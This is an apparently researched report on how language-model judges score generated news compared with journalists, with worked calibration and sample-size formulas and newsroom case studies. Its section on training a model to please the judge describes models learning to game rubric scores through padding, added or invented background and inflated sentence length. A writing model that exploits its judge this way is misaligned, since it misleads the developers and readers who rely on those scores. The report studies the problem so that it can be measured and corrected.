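The effect of language on judges' scores is real but too small to explain the offsets in news, which also appear in languages that judges score strictly. The fact-checking articles were in English, which is among the languages that judges score most strictly. Italian is another, yet most of Donati and colleagues' judges scored Italian news summaries higher than an expert did. Language may have added a little to the offset for ScoreRAG, which writes in Traditional Chinese. Language matters more for newsrooms that compare articles across languages, such as the broadcasters behind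 the Public Service Algorithm, who had their articles translated into English first.

### Judges that mark lower than people

Recent model judges of student essays are mostly harsher than human raters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with human raters on seven collections of texts with graded scales, including essays by learners of English, chatbot dialogues and long answers to questions. On six of the seven, all three models gave lower average scores than the raters. Asking for more reasoning or switching to a higher-priced model from each company did not change this.

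The largest gap was on the learners' essays. Human raters gave a 4 or 5 in 36.3% of their judgments, while none of these models did so in more than 4.2%. The researchers suspect that the raters followed conventions that the rubric left out. The top grade for grammar, for example, was labelled "native-like". A model that takes this label literally will hardly ever give a learner a 5, but a rater who has marked hundreds of learners may give it to the best of them. The researchers proposed this explanation after studying the errors and have not tested it. One exception was Perplexity's Decider, a specialised open model, which scored the same essays about as accurately as the human raters did.

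If they are right, a judge that lacks a professional standard can be too harsh as well as too lenient. Learners' essays have many visible faults that experienced raters forgive, while generated articles have few, and experienced journalists mark them down for what is missing. A model that scores only the visible text would therefore be too harsh on the essays and too generous to the articles. This would explain both sets of results better than a general tendency to be kind or strict, but no study has tested it by giving one judge both kinds of text.

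Sunkavalli also found that model judges were usually harsher than humans on essays. Eleven of the twelve judges scored Brazilian students' essays lower than the human markers did. The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, and the markers there might be generous. But on four sets of English essays, each marked by two trained raters, every judge scored below the human average. The judges' average shortfall ranged from 12 to 31% of the scale, while the two trained raters differed by about 1%. The judges had to answer with scores alone, so the results might differ for judges that write out their reasons first.

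The differences between judges were almost as striking as their differences from people, and a newer version could be either stricter or more lenient than the one before. On the 1000-point scale for the Brazilian essays, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 4.6 scored 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored 125 points higher than Nova Lite. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which analysed 14,882 judgments, also concluded that how recent a model is does not determine how harsh it is. Greater capability is therefore not a reason to assume that today's judges are stricter than ScoreRAG's.

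The form of the rubric can matter as much as the version. When Sunkavalli replaced five separate scores with one overall score, some judges became stricter and others more lenient, by up to about 0.8 standard deviations. Rewording the English rubric also changed which judges were strictest.

Severity can also depend on the quality of the text. On average, the twelve judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points higher than people did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Part of this is a statistical artefact. Some essays land in the weakest group because a human marker was unusually harsh, so any second score would tend to be higher. Sunkavalli used two independent raters to avoid this problem and still found the pattern in two of the four English sets. It was absent from the third and reversed in the fourth, a set of long narratives.

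### Panels that drift downwards

Some developers have several judges discuss a text before settling on a score, hoping they will correct one another. Song and colleagues paired a strict judge with a lenient one. Each first scored the text alone. Then, in each of four rounds, each judge saw the other's scores and reasons and could revise its own. The final score was the average of the two judges' scores.

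The scores that the strict and lenient judges agreed on were well below the midpoint between the scores that the two roles gave alone. The pair averaged 2.90 for the Korean essays, well below both the human average of 3.49 and the 3.35 of a single ordinary judge. For the news summaries, the pair averaged 3.83, compared with 3.94 for a single judge.

Discussion alone had little effect on the scores. When both judges had neutral instructions, they averaged 3.25 for essays and 3.96 for summaries, close to the single judge's scores. Hiding the numbers and letting the judges exchange only their reasons made the scores even lower. The strict judge may win because a specific complaint is easier to defend than a general impression that a text is good. The instructions encouraged this by telling the lenient judge to accept any real flaw its partner identified.

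The summaries are the closest match to news among these results, and even a single judge scored them 0.35 points lower than the human raters did. The prompt helps to explain this, because it described the model as a "strict and consistent evaluator" and included a warning against giving high scores to summaries that merely looked reasonable. The high human scores also help to explain it. The raters, summarisation experts in Haldar and colleagues' data, gave an average score of 4.29, which left far more room for a judge to score too low than too high. Li, Wu and colleagues used a different prompt and found GPT-4 more lenient than the same experts on coherence and more severe on relevance.

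### Looking for something bad

Several studies of misleading news also found models harsher than people. Most asked the model whether a particular fault was present. *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026) used eight judges (two models, each with four personas) to decide whether groups of texts expressed a disinformation narrative. The judges' majority verdicts agreed with the human majority about as well as people agreed with one another, with kappas of 0.53 to 0.64, but the judges tended to report disinformation more often than people did. GPT-4o found more bias and sensational language in Italian news than Pratelli and colleagues' annotators did, and Loru and colleagues' models wrongly labelled many reliable news sites as unreliable.

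A judge's leniency may depend on whether "yes" is the favorable answer. A judge with a mild tendency to say yes will be lenient when asked whether an article is accurate and severe when asked whether it is misleading. The copy-editing study by Shaib and colleagues fits this explanation, since GPT-5 rarely called a text slop but seems to have reported far more bias than the editors when asked about bias alone. Models may also have learned to be especially wary of disinformation. Asking the same judge both versions of a question about the same articles would help separate the two explanations.

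Agreement among model judges does not show whether they or human readers are right. *Beyond Surface Judgments* (2026) compared models with readers of machine-written disinformation and found that the models agreed far more with one another than with the readers. Readers may also judge differently from journalists. If a reader believes a false article and a model does not, the model is harsher than the reader but may judge the article much as a fact-checker would. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), a judge sorted generated news-like items by how credible and shareable they seemed. People trusted the accepted items only 0.29 points more than the rejected ones on a five-point scale, so the judge's approval only weakly predicted readers' trust.

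### What decides the sign

The human scores vary more from study to study than the judges' scores do. For ScoreRAG's two systems and Song and colleagues' news summaries, the average scores from judges with an ordinary prompt range from 3.94 to 4.64, a spread of 0.70. The human averages for the same texts range from 3.08 to 4.29, a spread of 1.21. This comparison is rough because the judges were different models with different rubrics, but it suggests that when judges score above people in one study and below them in another, the difference can be due as much to the people and the texts as to the models.

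A model judge could look lenient or harsh on the same set of articles, depending on which human raters it is compared with. The journalism students in Baptista and colleagues' study preferred ChatGPT's stories to published ones, so a judge that is lenient by a fact-checker's standard might look strict compared with students like these.

A reference can also move scores in either direction. GPT-5-mini stopped being lenient once it had objective information, and Kranti and Vajjala's judges accepted fewer wrong answers when given the correct answer. An incomplete reference can make a judge too harsh on a reporter's original findings.

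The evidence most strongly suggests that model judges overrate generated news because they start from a generous score and miss some faults. In the fact-checking study, the judge scored articles about a point too high on whether they explained why a claim was worth checking, a criterion that articles fail by leaving something out. ScoreRAG's judge was most generous to articles written without sources, which probably lacked the most. Professional raters who think about publication would widen the gap further. The choice of model could shift scores in either direction, and essay judges from the same company have differed by more than a tenth of the scale from one version to the next.

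## What goes wrong when generated news is evaluated by a model alone?

When only a model evaluates generated news, a publisher may accept articles that journalists would reject, and a developer may overlook improvements that journalists would notice. If the developer also trains the writing model on the judge's scores, the writing model learns to produce whatever raises those scores, including padding.

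### A pass mark of 4

Suppose a publisher will only use a system that averages at least 4.0 on ScoreRAG's rubric. If it relied on Lin and Tsai's model judge alone, it would accept both of their systems, which scored 4.64 and 4.34. The journalists gave the same systems 3.83 and 3.08, so neither would meet the threshold by their ratings.

On a five-point scale, 4 is a natural choice of pass mark for "good", and at that mark the judge and the journalists would disagree about both systems. They disagree about ScoreRAG only when the mark is between 3.83 and 4.64, and about the zero-shot system only when it is between 3.08 and 4.34. At 3.0, both would pass the two systems, and at 4.7 both would fail them.

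The same problem arises when a publisher decides article by article. The table below shows how many of twenty articles from each system would score at least 4.0. Lin and Tsai show the spread of their scores only in charts, so the table assumes that each system's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.5.

| | Judge | Journalists |
|---|---|---|
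| ScoreRAG | 18 | 7 |
| Zero-shot | 15 | Fewer than 1 |

These are rough estimates, particularly for the judge, because real scores can't go above 5. Even so, a publisher using the zero-shot system would run about fifteen articles, and the journalists would have approved at most one of them.

Raising the mark to 4.5 would help less than it seems. On the same assumptions, the judge would still pass twelve ScoreRAG articles and seven zero-shot ones. Lin and Tsai noticed that some articles the journalists rated higher did not get higher scores from the judge, so the stricter mark might also reject some of the best articles.

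### How compression hides an improvement

Using a model judge alone can make it harder to tell which of two systems is better, even though that comparison needs no pass mark. The judge's scores for Lin and Tsai's systems differed by 0.30, while the journalists' scores differed by 0.75, and a smaller gap is harder to tell apart from chance.

Suppose the developer scores n articles from each system. Call the standard deviation of the scores σ and the true gap between the systems' averages δ. The gap that the developer measures will differ from δ by chance, with a standard error of

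σ√(2/n)

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 5% significance level, which requires δ to be about 2.8 standard errors. Setting δ equal to 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

n ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

The number of articles needed is therefore proportional to the square of the ratio of the spread (σ) to the gap. If σ is 0.75, the journalists' gap of 0.75 requires 16 articles per system, and the judge's gap of 0.30 requires 100. That is (0.75/0.30)², or 6.25, times as many, and this multiple is the same for any σ that the judge and the journalists share.

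When a model judge shrinks all score gaps by the same proportion, the smallest improvements require the most additional articles to detect. If journalists would rate a new version 0.2 points higher and the judge shrinks that gap to 0.08, the developer needs about 1,400 articles per version instead of 225. A developer who tests fifty will probably see no clear difference and may drop a change that journalists would have preferred.

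The figure of 6.25 is too high if the judge's scores are also less spread out than the journalists'. If the judge shrank every difference by the same proportion, σ and δ would fall together, and 16 articles would still be enough. If its σ were 0.5 instead of 0.75, the evaluation would need 44 articles.

The spread of scores should shrink somewhat when the average is high, because there is less room for variation. On a scale from 1 to 5, scores that average 4.64 can have a standard deviation of at most 1.14, compared with 1.82 for scores that average 3.83. Judges can also bunch their scores in the middle of the scale. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), which compared automatic measures with 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas, found that model judges often gave nearly identical, mediocre scores.

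The judge's scores for ScoreRAG were tightly clustered, while those for the other system were much more spread out, so the true penalty is unknown. Lin and Tsai interpret the cluster as evidence that ScoreRAG writes more consistently. That may be true, but a judge that gives high marks to nearly everything would also produce a tight cluster just below the top of the scale. Such a judge could still show that one system is better on average, but it would be of little use for finding the few bad articles that the better system writes.

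### When more articles do not help

Scoring 100 articles instead of 16 costs very little with a model, so a developer can often overcome compression by testing more articles. But a larger sample reduces only random error. In the fact-checking study, the judge put Storm slightly ahead of Vanilla-GPT, but the fact-checkers would rather have started from scratch than use Storm's articles. Testing more claims would have made a developer more confident in the wrong choice.

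Model judges can also reverse a large difference, particularly when people wrote some of the texts. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but a Qwen model judging overall usefulness gave those reviews an Elo rating of 310 and GPT-5.2's a rating of 2490. Elo ratings summarise wins in pairwise contests, and on the usual scale a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss, so the judge preferred GPT-5.2's reviews almost every time.

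The study of research ideas found a milder version of this. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the novelty of machine-generated hypotheses at 6.67 on average and that of the scientists' own at 4.36, but the expert ratings did not support such a difference. A newsroom that relied on a model to compare its reporters' articles with generated ones might draw the same kind of false conclusion, although the evidence here comes from literature reviews and hypotheses rather than news.

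### Training a model to please the judge

Developers can use a judge's scores to train a model as well as to test it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several versions of a text, a judge scores them, and training makes text like the high-scoring versions more likely. If the judge gives worse writing higher scores, training will make the model write worse. Publishing the highest-scoring of ten drafts has a similar effect on what readers see, even though the model itself doesn't change.

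The most direct evidence comes from a Meta study of research papers. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from each of a set of high-quality computer-science papers. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 wrote replacements of about the same length. Both models then compared each replacement with the expert's original, in both orders. They preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the researchers instead used rubrics that GPT-5.6 had generated for each section, the replacement scored higher every time.

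An early set of generated rubrics consisted of long checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. A model could score well by restating material from the whole paper, while the expert lost marks for leaving out details that belonged in another section. A judge that rewards background in news could similarly penalise a concise report, and a model trained on ScoreRAG's rubric could learn to add background, whether accurate or invented.

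The researchers then revised the instructions for generating rubrics until the experts' sections scored higher than the models', and trained Qwen3.5-27B on the new rubrics. The results show that what a model learns from such training can be narrow. The table gives the model's scores on two sets of rubrics, scaled so that the experts' original sections score 10.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
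| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 |
| After training on the first set | 11.0 | 7.0 |
| After training on both sets | 11.3 | 10.4 |

After the first round, the model had overtaken the experts on the rubrics used in training but had become much worse on the others. This was partly because the researchers had built the other rubrics to expose faults that the trained model still had. But the training rubrics alone would have shown only improvement.

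Training on better rubrics also changed the model's writing in ways that the rubrics did not measure. When the researchers trained Qwen to continue stories by published authors, its rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, but its average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the authors' own writing. Adding a simple program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths and punctuation brought the average down to 20 words without lowering the rubric score.

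People checked very little of this work. In a blind comparison of sections from their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained Qwen model's text to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. A similar check on stories came out at 19 to 1. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that these 38 judgments are the human evidence behind a Meta researcher's claim to have solved AI slop. Neither check compared the models' text with the experts' originals. The study assumes that the originals are better, which is plausible for well-chosen papers, so the 63.5% to 84.6% is a rate of preferring machine text, not a measured error rate.

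The researchers also tried the method on Wikipedia articles, which are probably closer to news than stories or research papers. It worked much less well, raising Qwen's score from 2.7 to only 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9 without the training. They blame this partly on the judge used in training, which may have been too weak to recognise good encyclopedia writing.

### Norwegian newsrooms: the model checks first

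VG, Norway's largest newspaper, uses a model as a first filter and keeps people responsible for the result. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, reports that an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of the paper's roughly 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions before a journalist sees them. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six suggestions across all the newsrooms that use the system. The journalist checks the rest, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

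The rejection rate shows that the filter saves journalists from reading many suggestions, but it doesn't measure the filter's accuracy. Measuring accuracy would require knowing how many of the suggestions it rejected were good and how many it accepted were bad.

At Bergens Tidende, a regional daily with the same owner, AI is not allowed to write the 15 to 20 stories that reporters produce each day, but it writes a short version of each finished story. The reporter checks the short version, and then an editor looks at it. The paper's development editor estimates that the reporter's check takes between a few seconds and two minutes, while writing the short version by hand would take three to five minutes. The development editor also estimates that one version in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or it misses what the reporter considers the main point. Invented facts are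 very rare.

Trattner, whose research centre receives funding from Bergens Tidende and its owner, stresses that these are estimates and argues that the check is quick because the person doing it already knows the story. The reporter can easily spot when an article misses the main point, but a model judge may not, since nothing in the text is wrong.

### AlaskaNews: mostly automatic publication

No reporter has that knowledge when an AI agent finds and writes the story. AlaskaNews.com, a local news site, runs mostly on such agents. *Twin tech founders who left Seattle for Alaska bet on an AI* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that its founders, the twin technology entrepreneurs Lee and Lucas Brown, want to replace the traditional newsroom with AI. The site's main agent, Walter, is named after the newsreader Walter Cronkite. According to Marketplace's *Behind the screens* (2026), the site publishes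 about twenty local items a day, and by 21 September 2026 it listed more than 4,700 articles.

Chua (2026) explains in *Judgment Call* that Walter searches public documents, filings, videos and announcements for signs of news, such as votes, deadlines, spending and legal changes. The site publishes most of the resulting stories automatically, and people review some of them.

Alaska News labels its agents' stories as AI and promises that every article links to its source material. The links would make it fairly easy for a model or a reader to check whether an article matches its source, but they don't help either judge whether the story was worth writing. One item on the September front page reported that a subsidiary of an Alaskan company had won a $110,693 federal contract to supply a medical coder to a health centre in Kansas. Almost nobody in Alaska could be interested in that article,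 even if it matched the contract exactly.

Nathaniel Herz, the *Anchorage Press* editor who interviewed Walter, objected that the site publishes more than any reader would want to sort through. Chua replies that editors have always chosen stories partly because space and staff were limited, and that these limits are disappearing. Many of Walter's stories cover events that nobody else reports, so a mediocre report on a public meeting may be better than none. That is a reasonable defence of dull articles, but a false report of a vote can be worse than no report.

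Twenty items a day is also few enough for people to check. An editor who spent ten minutes comparing each one with its source would need a little over three hours.

### Objection AI: a model as tribunal

Automated evaluation can also harm journalists by being too harsh. In the spring of 2026, the lawyer Aron D'Souza launched Objection AI, which he described as a "private AI tribunal" for disputing statements in the media. Its backers include the investor Peter Thiel, who funded the lawsuit that destroyed Gawker Media. Parmar (2026) reports in *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism* that the service took up questions such as whether the podcaster Joe Rogan had promoted a "horse dewormer" as a cure for Covid-19, and whether Benjamin Netanyahu is a war criminal, as Senator Bernie Sanders had claimed.

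The Rogan and Netanyahu examples are both hard cases for a model judge. It can look up what Rogan said about ivermectin, but it is a question of emphasis whether "horse dewormer" fairly describes a drug that people also take. The claim about Netanyahu depends on law as well as disputed facts, so there is no agreed answer to give the judge as a reference.

The company took the site down in late May. D'Souza told Parmar that customers had asked for more complex investigations. On the site, the company now promises a rebuilt version based on primary sources.

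Parmar does not report how accurate the verdicts were, but Wilde and colleagues' results give some idea of the risk. Their judge of factual claims appears to have wrongly rejected about one in ten of the claims that experts had accepted (40% of a quarter). At that rate, an article with twenty sound claims would have two of them wrongly rejected on average. This is tolerable for a developer comparing systems, but not for a reporter whose reputation depends on the verdict.

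### How news organisations choose their tests

*Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism* (Dungee, 2026), a review for the Center for News, Technology and Innovation, found that researchers have studied many uses of AI in journalism but paid little attention to how news providers should evaluate the tools. The review had to draw on other fields for its starting point.

In an introductory note, the centre's director, Amy Mitchell, argues that no single set of measures suits every use, because the right test depends on the problem, the data and what staff will do with the output. Mitchell also asks for research on how well human review works and on how to adjust evaluations when models change. Newsrooms that add a human check need to know how many errors the reviewer misses, and those that rely on a model judge need to know whether a new version has changed the scores.

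General benchmarks can't replace a newsroom's own tests. CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI had promoted as better at reasoning about images. GPT-5 was slightly better than earlier models at working out when, where and by whom a photo was taken, but in tests by the investigative group Bellingcat, it was much worse than an older OpenAI model at identifying locations. The article recommends that newsrooms design "fail tests" around the tasks and mistakes they care about most. It also describes a workshop where 23 journalists tried to plan a shared benchmark for news and found it difficult because editorial needs vary so much.

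### The case for automated judging

Professional ratings are too slow and expensive for many of the tasks given to model judges. In the fact-checking study, the judge scored 3,681 articles, three systems' articles on each of 1,227 claims. A fact-checker spending fifteen minutes on each article would need about 920 hours, or 23 forty-hour weeks. The fact-checkers in the study covered 12 claims. A developer who changes a prompt several times a week can't ask professionals to rate the articles again each time, so without a model judge there would often be no evaluation.

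A model judge is also easier to keep constant than a group of journalists. A developer can record the model version, rubric and prompt, then score next year's articles in nearly the same way, whereas the original journalists may be unavailable or have changed their standards. This works only while the model's maker keeps that version available, because a replacement can score quite differently.

Judges are most useful when the systems differ widely, as the crude and competent methods did in the fact-checking study. They also do better on some criteria than others. In *LitReview Arena*, the judge that rated human reviews so poorly had a correlation of 0.55 with experts on whether a review covered the relevant literature. A developer can therefore use a judge to discard failed versions and leave the close decisions to professionals.

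Stronger models may make better judges. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six dimensions without knowing which system had produced them. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another. GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts', compared with 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model. Astra's scores therefore matched the experts' about as closely as the experts' matched one another, since a difference of 0.02 is too small to be meaningful with so few ideas and experts.

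The larger study of research ideas had much less favourable results. Its judges scored between 0.53 and 0.61 when comparing two ideas directly, and their preferences shifted when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning. The study included older models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which may explain part of the difference, although the two studies also used different ideas and measures.

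Astra's result does not show whether it would apply a pass mark as the experts would. Correlation does not change when a judge scores every article higher by the same amount, so a judge that ranked articles as well as any journalist could still pass both of Lin and Tsai's systems at a pass mark of 4.0.

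## How can a judge's scores be brought closer to journalists' ratings?

If a judge ranks articles as journalists do but scores them too high, lowering its scores is enough. If it ranks them differently, it needs clearer instructions or more evidence, because adjusting the scores won't reveal faults the judge missed. To tell which problem its judge has, a newsroom needs a calibration set, which is a collection of articles scored by both the judge and professional raters.

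### Anchors and graded examples

The prompt is the easiest place to start. An anchor is a description or an example that fixes what a grade means, and ScoreRAG's rubric lacks one for two of its five grades. Haldar and colleagues wrote one for every grade. In their rubric for consistency with the source, a 4 allows one minor imprecision that isn't a factual error, and a 3 allows one clear distortion. Anchors can also make scores worse, and those in their fluency rubric probably did because they penalised missing capitals.

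Writing good anchors takes skill. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that grades a user's rubric against a second rubric that sets out what a good rubric contains, and then suggests improvements. In an experiment with 36 people, those who used it wrote better rubrics than those who used simpler tools. A model did much of the scoring, and the researchers checked it against an expert-annotated dataset and two human experts. The paper also cites evidence that people add, split and revise their criteria as they read more texts. Journalists should therefore mark a batch of articles with a draft rubric and revise it before the real scoring begins.

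The prompt can include graded examples, which are articles with the scores that journalists gave them. For a lenient judge, the most useful example is probably a fluent article that earned a 3, with the journalists' reasons. The evidence that examples help is mixed, and they hardly helped GPT-5 find the faults that Shaib and colleagues' copy-editors had marked.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, had more success with answers to health questions in three Indian languages. Three open models had an average correlation of only 0.08 with human scores, and examples in the prompt raised it to 0.12. The best result, 0.18, came from a 24-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on human ratings and then showed human-rated examples. GPT-5.5 reached 0.12 without examples. Combining training with examples helped on all four criteria, but the researchers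 tried it on only one model, and 0.18 is still a weak correlation.

### The choice of scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on three scales. The items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, included news summaries. The table shows the intraclass correlation between the students' and the models' average scores. This measure is lower when one group scores consistently higher than the other.

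| Scale | All items | News summaries | Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.582 | 0.517 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.463 | 0.570 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.567 | 0.470 |

The scale from 0 to 5 did best overall, but its lead over 0 to 100 is small, and on chatbot answers 0 to 10 did better than either. The poor overall result for 0 to 10 may be partly due to the students who did the rating. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on the 0 to 5 scale to 0.836 on the 0 to 10 scale, while agreement among the six women hardly changed. Raters could use fractions such as 3.5 on every scale, and the study didn't test a scale from 1 to 5 like ScoreRAG's.

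These results are a modest reason for a newsroom to choose a short scale and a stronger reason not to change scales partway through a project. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the news summaries similarly on all three scales (0.895), but a small Mistral model did not (0.597). Doubling such a model's 0-to-5 scores would not reproduce its 0-to-10 scores.

### Why subtracting a constant fails

Subtracting a single offset from a lenient judge's scores lowers them all equally, so it doesn't change the gap between systems. Lin and Tsai's judge scored ScoreRAG 0.81 above the journalists' rating and the zero-shot system 1.26 above. Subtracting the average of the two, about 1.04, would give the systems 3.6 and 3.3, compared with the journalists' 3.83 and 3.08. The gap would still be 0.30, while the journalists' gap was 0.75.

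A line can stretch the gap as well as move the scores. Its slope is the journalists' gap divided by the judge's gap:

0.75 / 0.30 = 2.5

The line has to pass through the zero-shot system's pair of averages, so

journalist score = 3.08 + 2.5 × (judge score − 4.34)

Entering a judge score of 4.64 into the line gives a journal
 rating of 3.83, as it should. The line can also convert a pass mark, so a publisher who wants articles that journalists would score at 4.0 should require a judge score of about 4.71.

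Two points are only enough to illustrate the method. A line fits any two points perfectly, so the fit doesn't show that the line is right. If the journalists had happened to read slightly better zero-shot articles and rated them 3.38, the slope would have been 1.5. The line also fails outside the range of the data, since it converts a judge score of 3.5 to 0.98, below the scale's minimum.

Stretching the scores also enlarges their errors. If the judge's average for a system is uncertain by 0.1 points, the corrected average is uncertain by 0.25, even if the line is exactly right. The correction therefore restores the size of an improvement but doesn't make it easier to distinguish from chance, so a developer still needs as many articles as before to detect it.

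### Calibrating on individual articles

A real calibration set has two scores for each article, one from the journalists and one from the judge, and there are two common ways to fit a line to these pairs. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.8 for the journalists' scores and 0.4 for the judge's, with a correlation of 0.5.

Least squares fits the line with the smallest total squared error. Its slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the journalists' standard deviation to the judge's, or 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.4 = 1. The line gives the best linear estimate of how journalists would score a particular article, but the corrected scores are still half as spread out as the journalists'.

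The other method matches the average and the standard deviation but leaves out the correlation, so the slope is 2 and the corrected scores are as spread out as the journalists'. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends this method for introducing a new judge, because it makes the new scores comparable with human scores and with those of earlier judges. However, when the correlation is only 0.5, much of the restored spread is noise, and the corrected scores for individual articles can be further from the journalists' scores than with least squares.

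More flexible methods replace the line with a curve. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) matches ranks, so an article at the judge's 90th percentile receives the score at the human raters' 90th percentile. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never turns a higher judge score into a lower human one. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used it on a panel of models that was about one point stricter than medical experts. Fitting to 300 expert scores brought the average offset to zero, but isotonic regression always does this on the data used for fitting, so the result doesn't show that the correction would work on new cases.

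The right method depends partly on how many ratings a newsroom can collect. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fitted its corrections to between 20 and 320 human labels and consistently improved on the raw judgments. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a linear correction with a flexible one on scores from 1 to 5. With 100 pairs, the linear method reproduced the spread of the reference scores better and was about as accurate on single items. With 1,500, the flexible method did better on every measure. Few newsrooms will have 1,500 articles with professional ratings, so the linear correction is the sensible default.

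Calibration can also lower agreement on some criteria while raising it on others. Haldar and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to 1,280 news summaries with expert ratings and tested it on 320 others. On fluency, calibration raised Krippendorff's alpha from −0.42 to 0.29 for Gemma 3 and from −0.11 to 0.29 for Qwen 3.5. The experts had given 86% of the summaries a 5 for fluency, and the judges had scored most of those lower. The judges' rankings still had a weak positive correlation with the experts', so the disagreement came largely from how the judges used the scale, which calibration can correct. On the other three criteria, where the judges' scores already agreed moderately well with the experts', calibration lowered agreement in five of six cases. For Qwen 3.5 on relevance, alpha fell from 0.52 to 0.30.

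A correction line with a positive slope keeps systems in the order the judge ranked them, so it cannot correct a judge that puts two systems in the wrong order. In the fact-checking study, the judge gave Storm 4.32 and Vanilla-GPT 4.11 for evidence presentation, while the fact-checkers gave them 3.29 and 3.62. A line through those two points has a slope of about −1.6, so articles the judge scored higher would get lower corrected scores. If the slope is also negative with a calibration set of reasonable size, the judge is unsuitable for that dimension.

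Adding more judges may not help either. In a second test by Mukherjee and colleagues, five judges and three human raters assessed answers about health, finance and daily life in eight Indian languages. For language quality, the average correlation was 0.36 among the judges' scores and also 0.36 among the human raters' scores, but only 0.21 between the two groups. The researchers estimated that even an unlimited panel of similar judges would agree with people less than one more human rater would. But for a criterion whose requirements a rater could verify, two judges were enough to match a human rater.

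### Correcting a pass rate

A publisher may only need to know what share of a system's articles is good enough to print. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that epidemiologists devised for imperfect medical tests. The correction uses the judge's sensitivity (true positive rate) and specificity (true negative rate), measured on the calibration set.

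The judge's passes consist of good articles that it rightly accepts and bad ones that it wrongly accepts:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and passes 60% of a system's articles. The true share of good articles is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%. At that rate, 50 of every 100 articles are good, and the judge passes 45 of them. It also passes 15 of the 50 bad ones, for a total of 60.

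The correction works only if the judge does better than chance, because the denominator is zero when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. A small denominator magnifies errors in the observed rate. AICET's judges of feedback on code had a sensitivity of about 0.96 and a specificity of about 0.25, which gives a denominator of 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of nearly five points in the corrected rate.

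Errors in the two rates matter as well. If n is the number of articles that only the judge has scored, and the calibration set contains m₁ articles that professionals passed and m₀ that they rejected, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

where p is the observed rate, θ the corrected rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The first term comes from the judge's sample and the other two from the calibration set.

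With 1,000 articles scored by the judge and 100 of each kind in the calibration set, the example works out as follows:

| | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 60% | ±3 points |
| Corrected, if both error rates were known exactly | 50% | ±5 points |
| Corrected, with error rates from the calibration set | 50% | ±10 points |

The uncorrected interval, from 57% to 63%, is the narrowest, but it does not contain the true rate. In simulations with these settings, Lee and colleagues found that uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true rate unless it was near 75%, where the two kinds of error cancel out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Even if the judge scored a million articles, the corrected interval's margin would shrink only from 10 points to 9, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the calibration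 set.

A newsroom that is going to pay for 200 professional verdicts could have professionals assess 200 of the system's articles directly, without using the judge. If the true rate were 50%, the margin of error would be about 7 points, which is smaller than the corrected judge can achieve. Lee and colleagues' result implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need both to be above about 85% to do better. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's choices between chatbot answers, reached that level, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

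Using a judge makes more sense when a developer has many systems to test, because one calibration set can serve for all of them. The correction still works when a new system writes a different share of good articles, provided the judge's two error rates stay the same. Subtracting a constant doesn't work when that share changes. In the example, the judge's pass rate was 10 points too high. If a worse system writes 20% good articles, the same judge will pass 42% of its articles. Subtracting 10 points gives 32%, while the formula gives the correct 20%.

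However, the error rates might change. A new system may write bad articles that are harder to detect, which would lower the judge's specificity. If the errors depend on something measurable, such as length, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the rates separately for short and long articles, correcting each group's score and then averaging. They also extend the formula to more than two grades by replacing the two rates with a table of how often each true grade receives each judge grade. A five-point scale requires estimating twenty separate rates, which takes a much larger calibration set.

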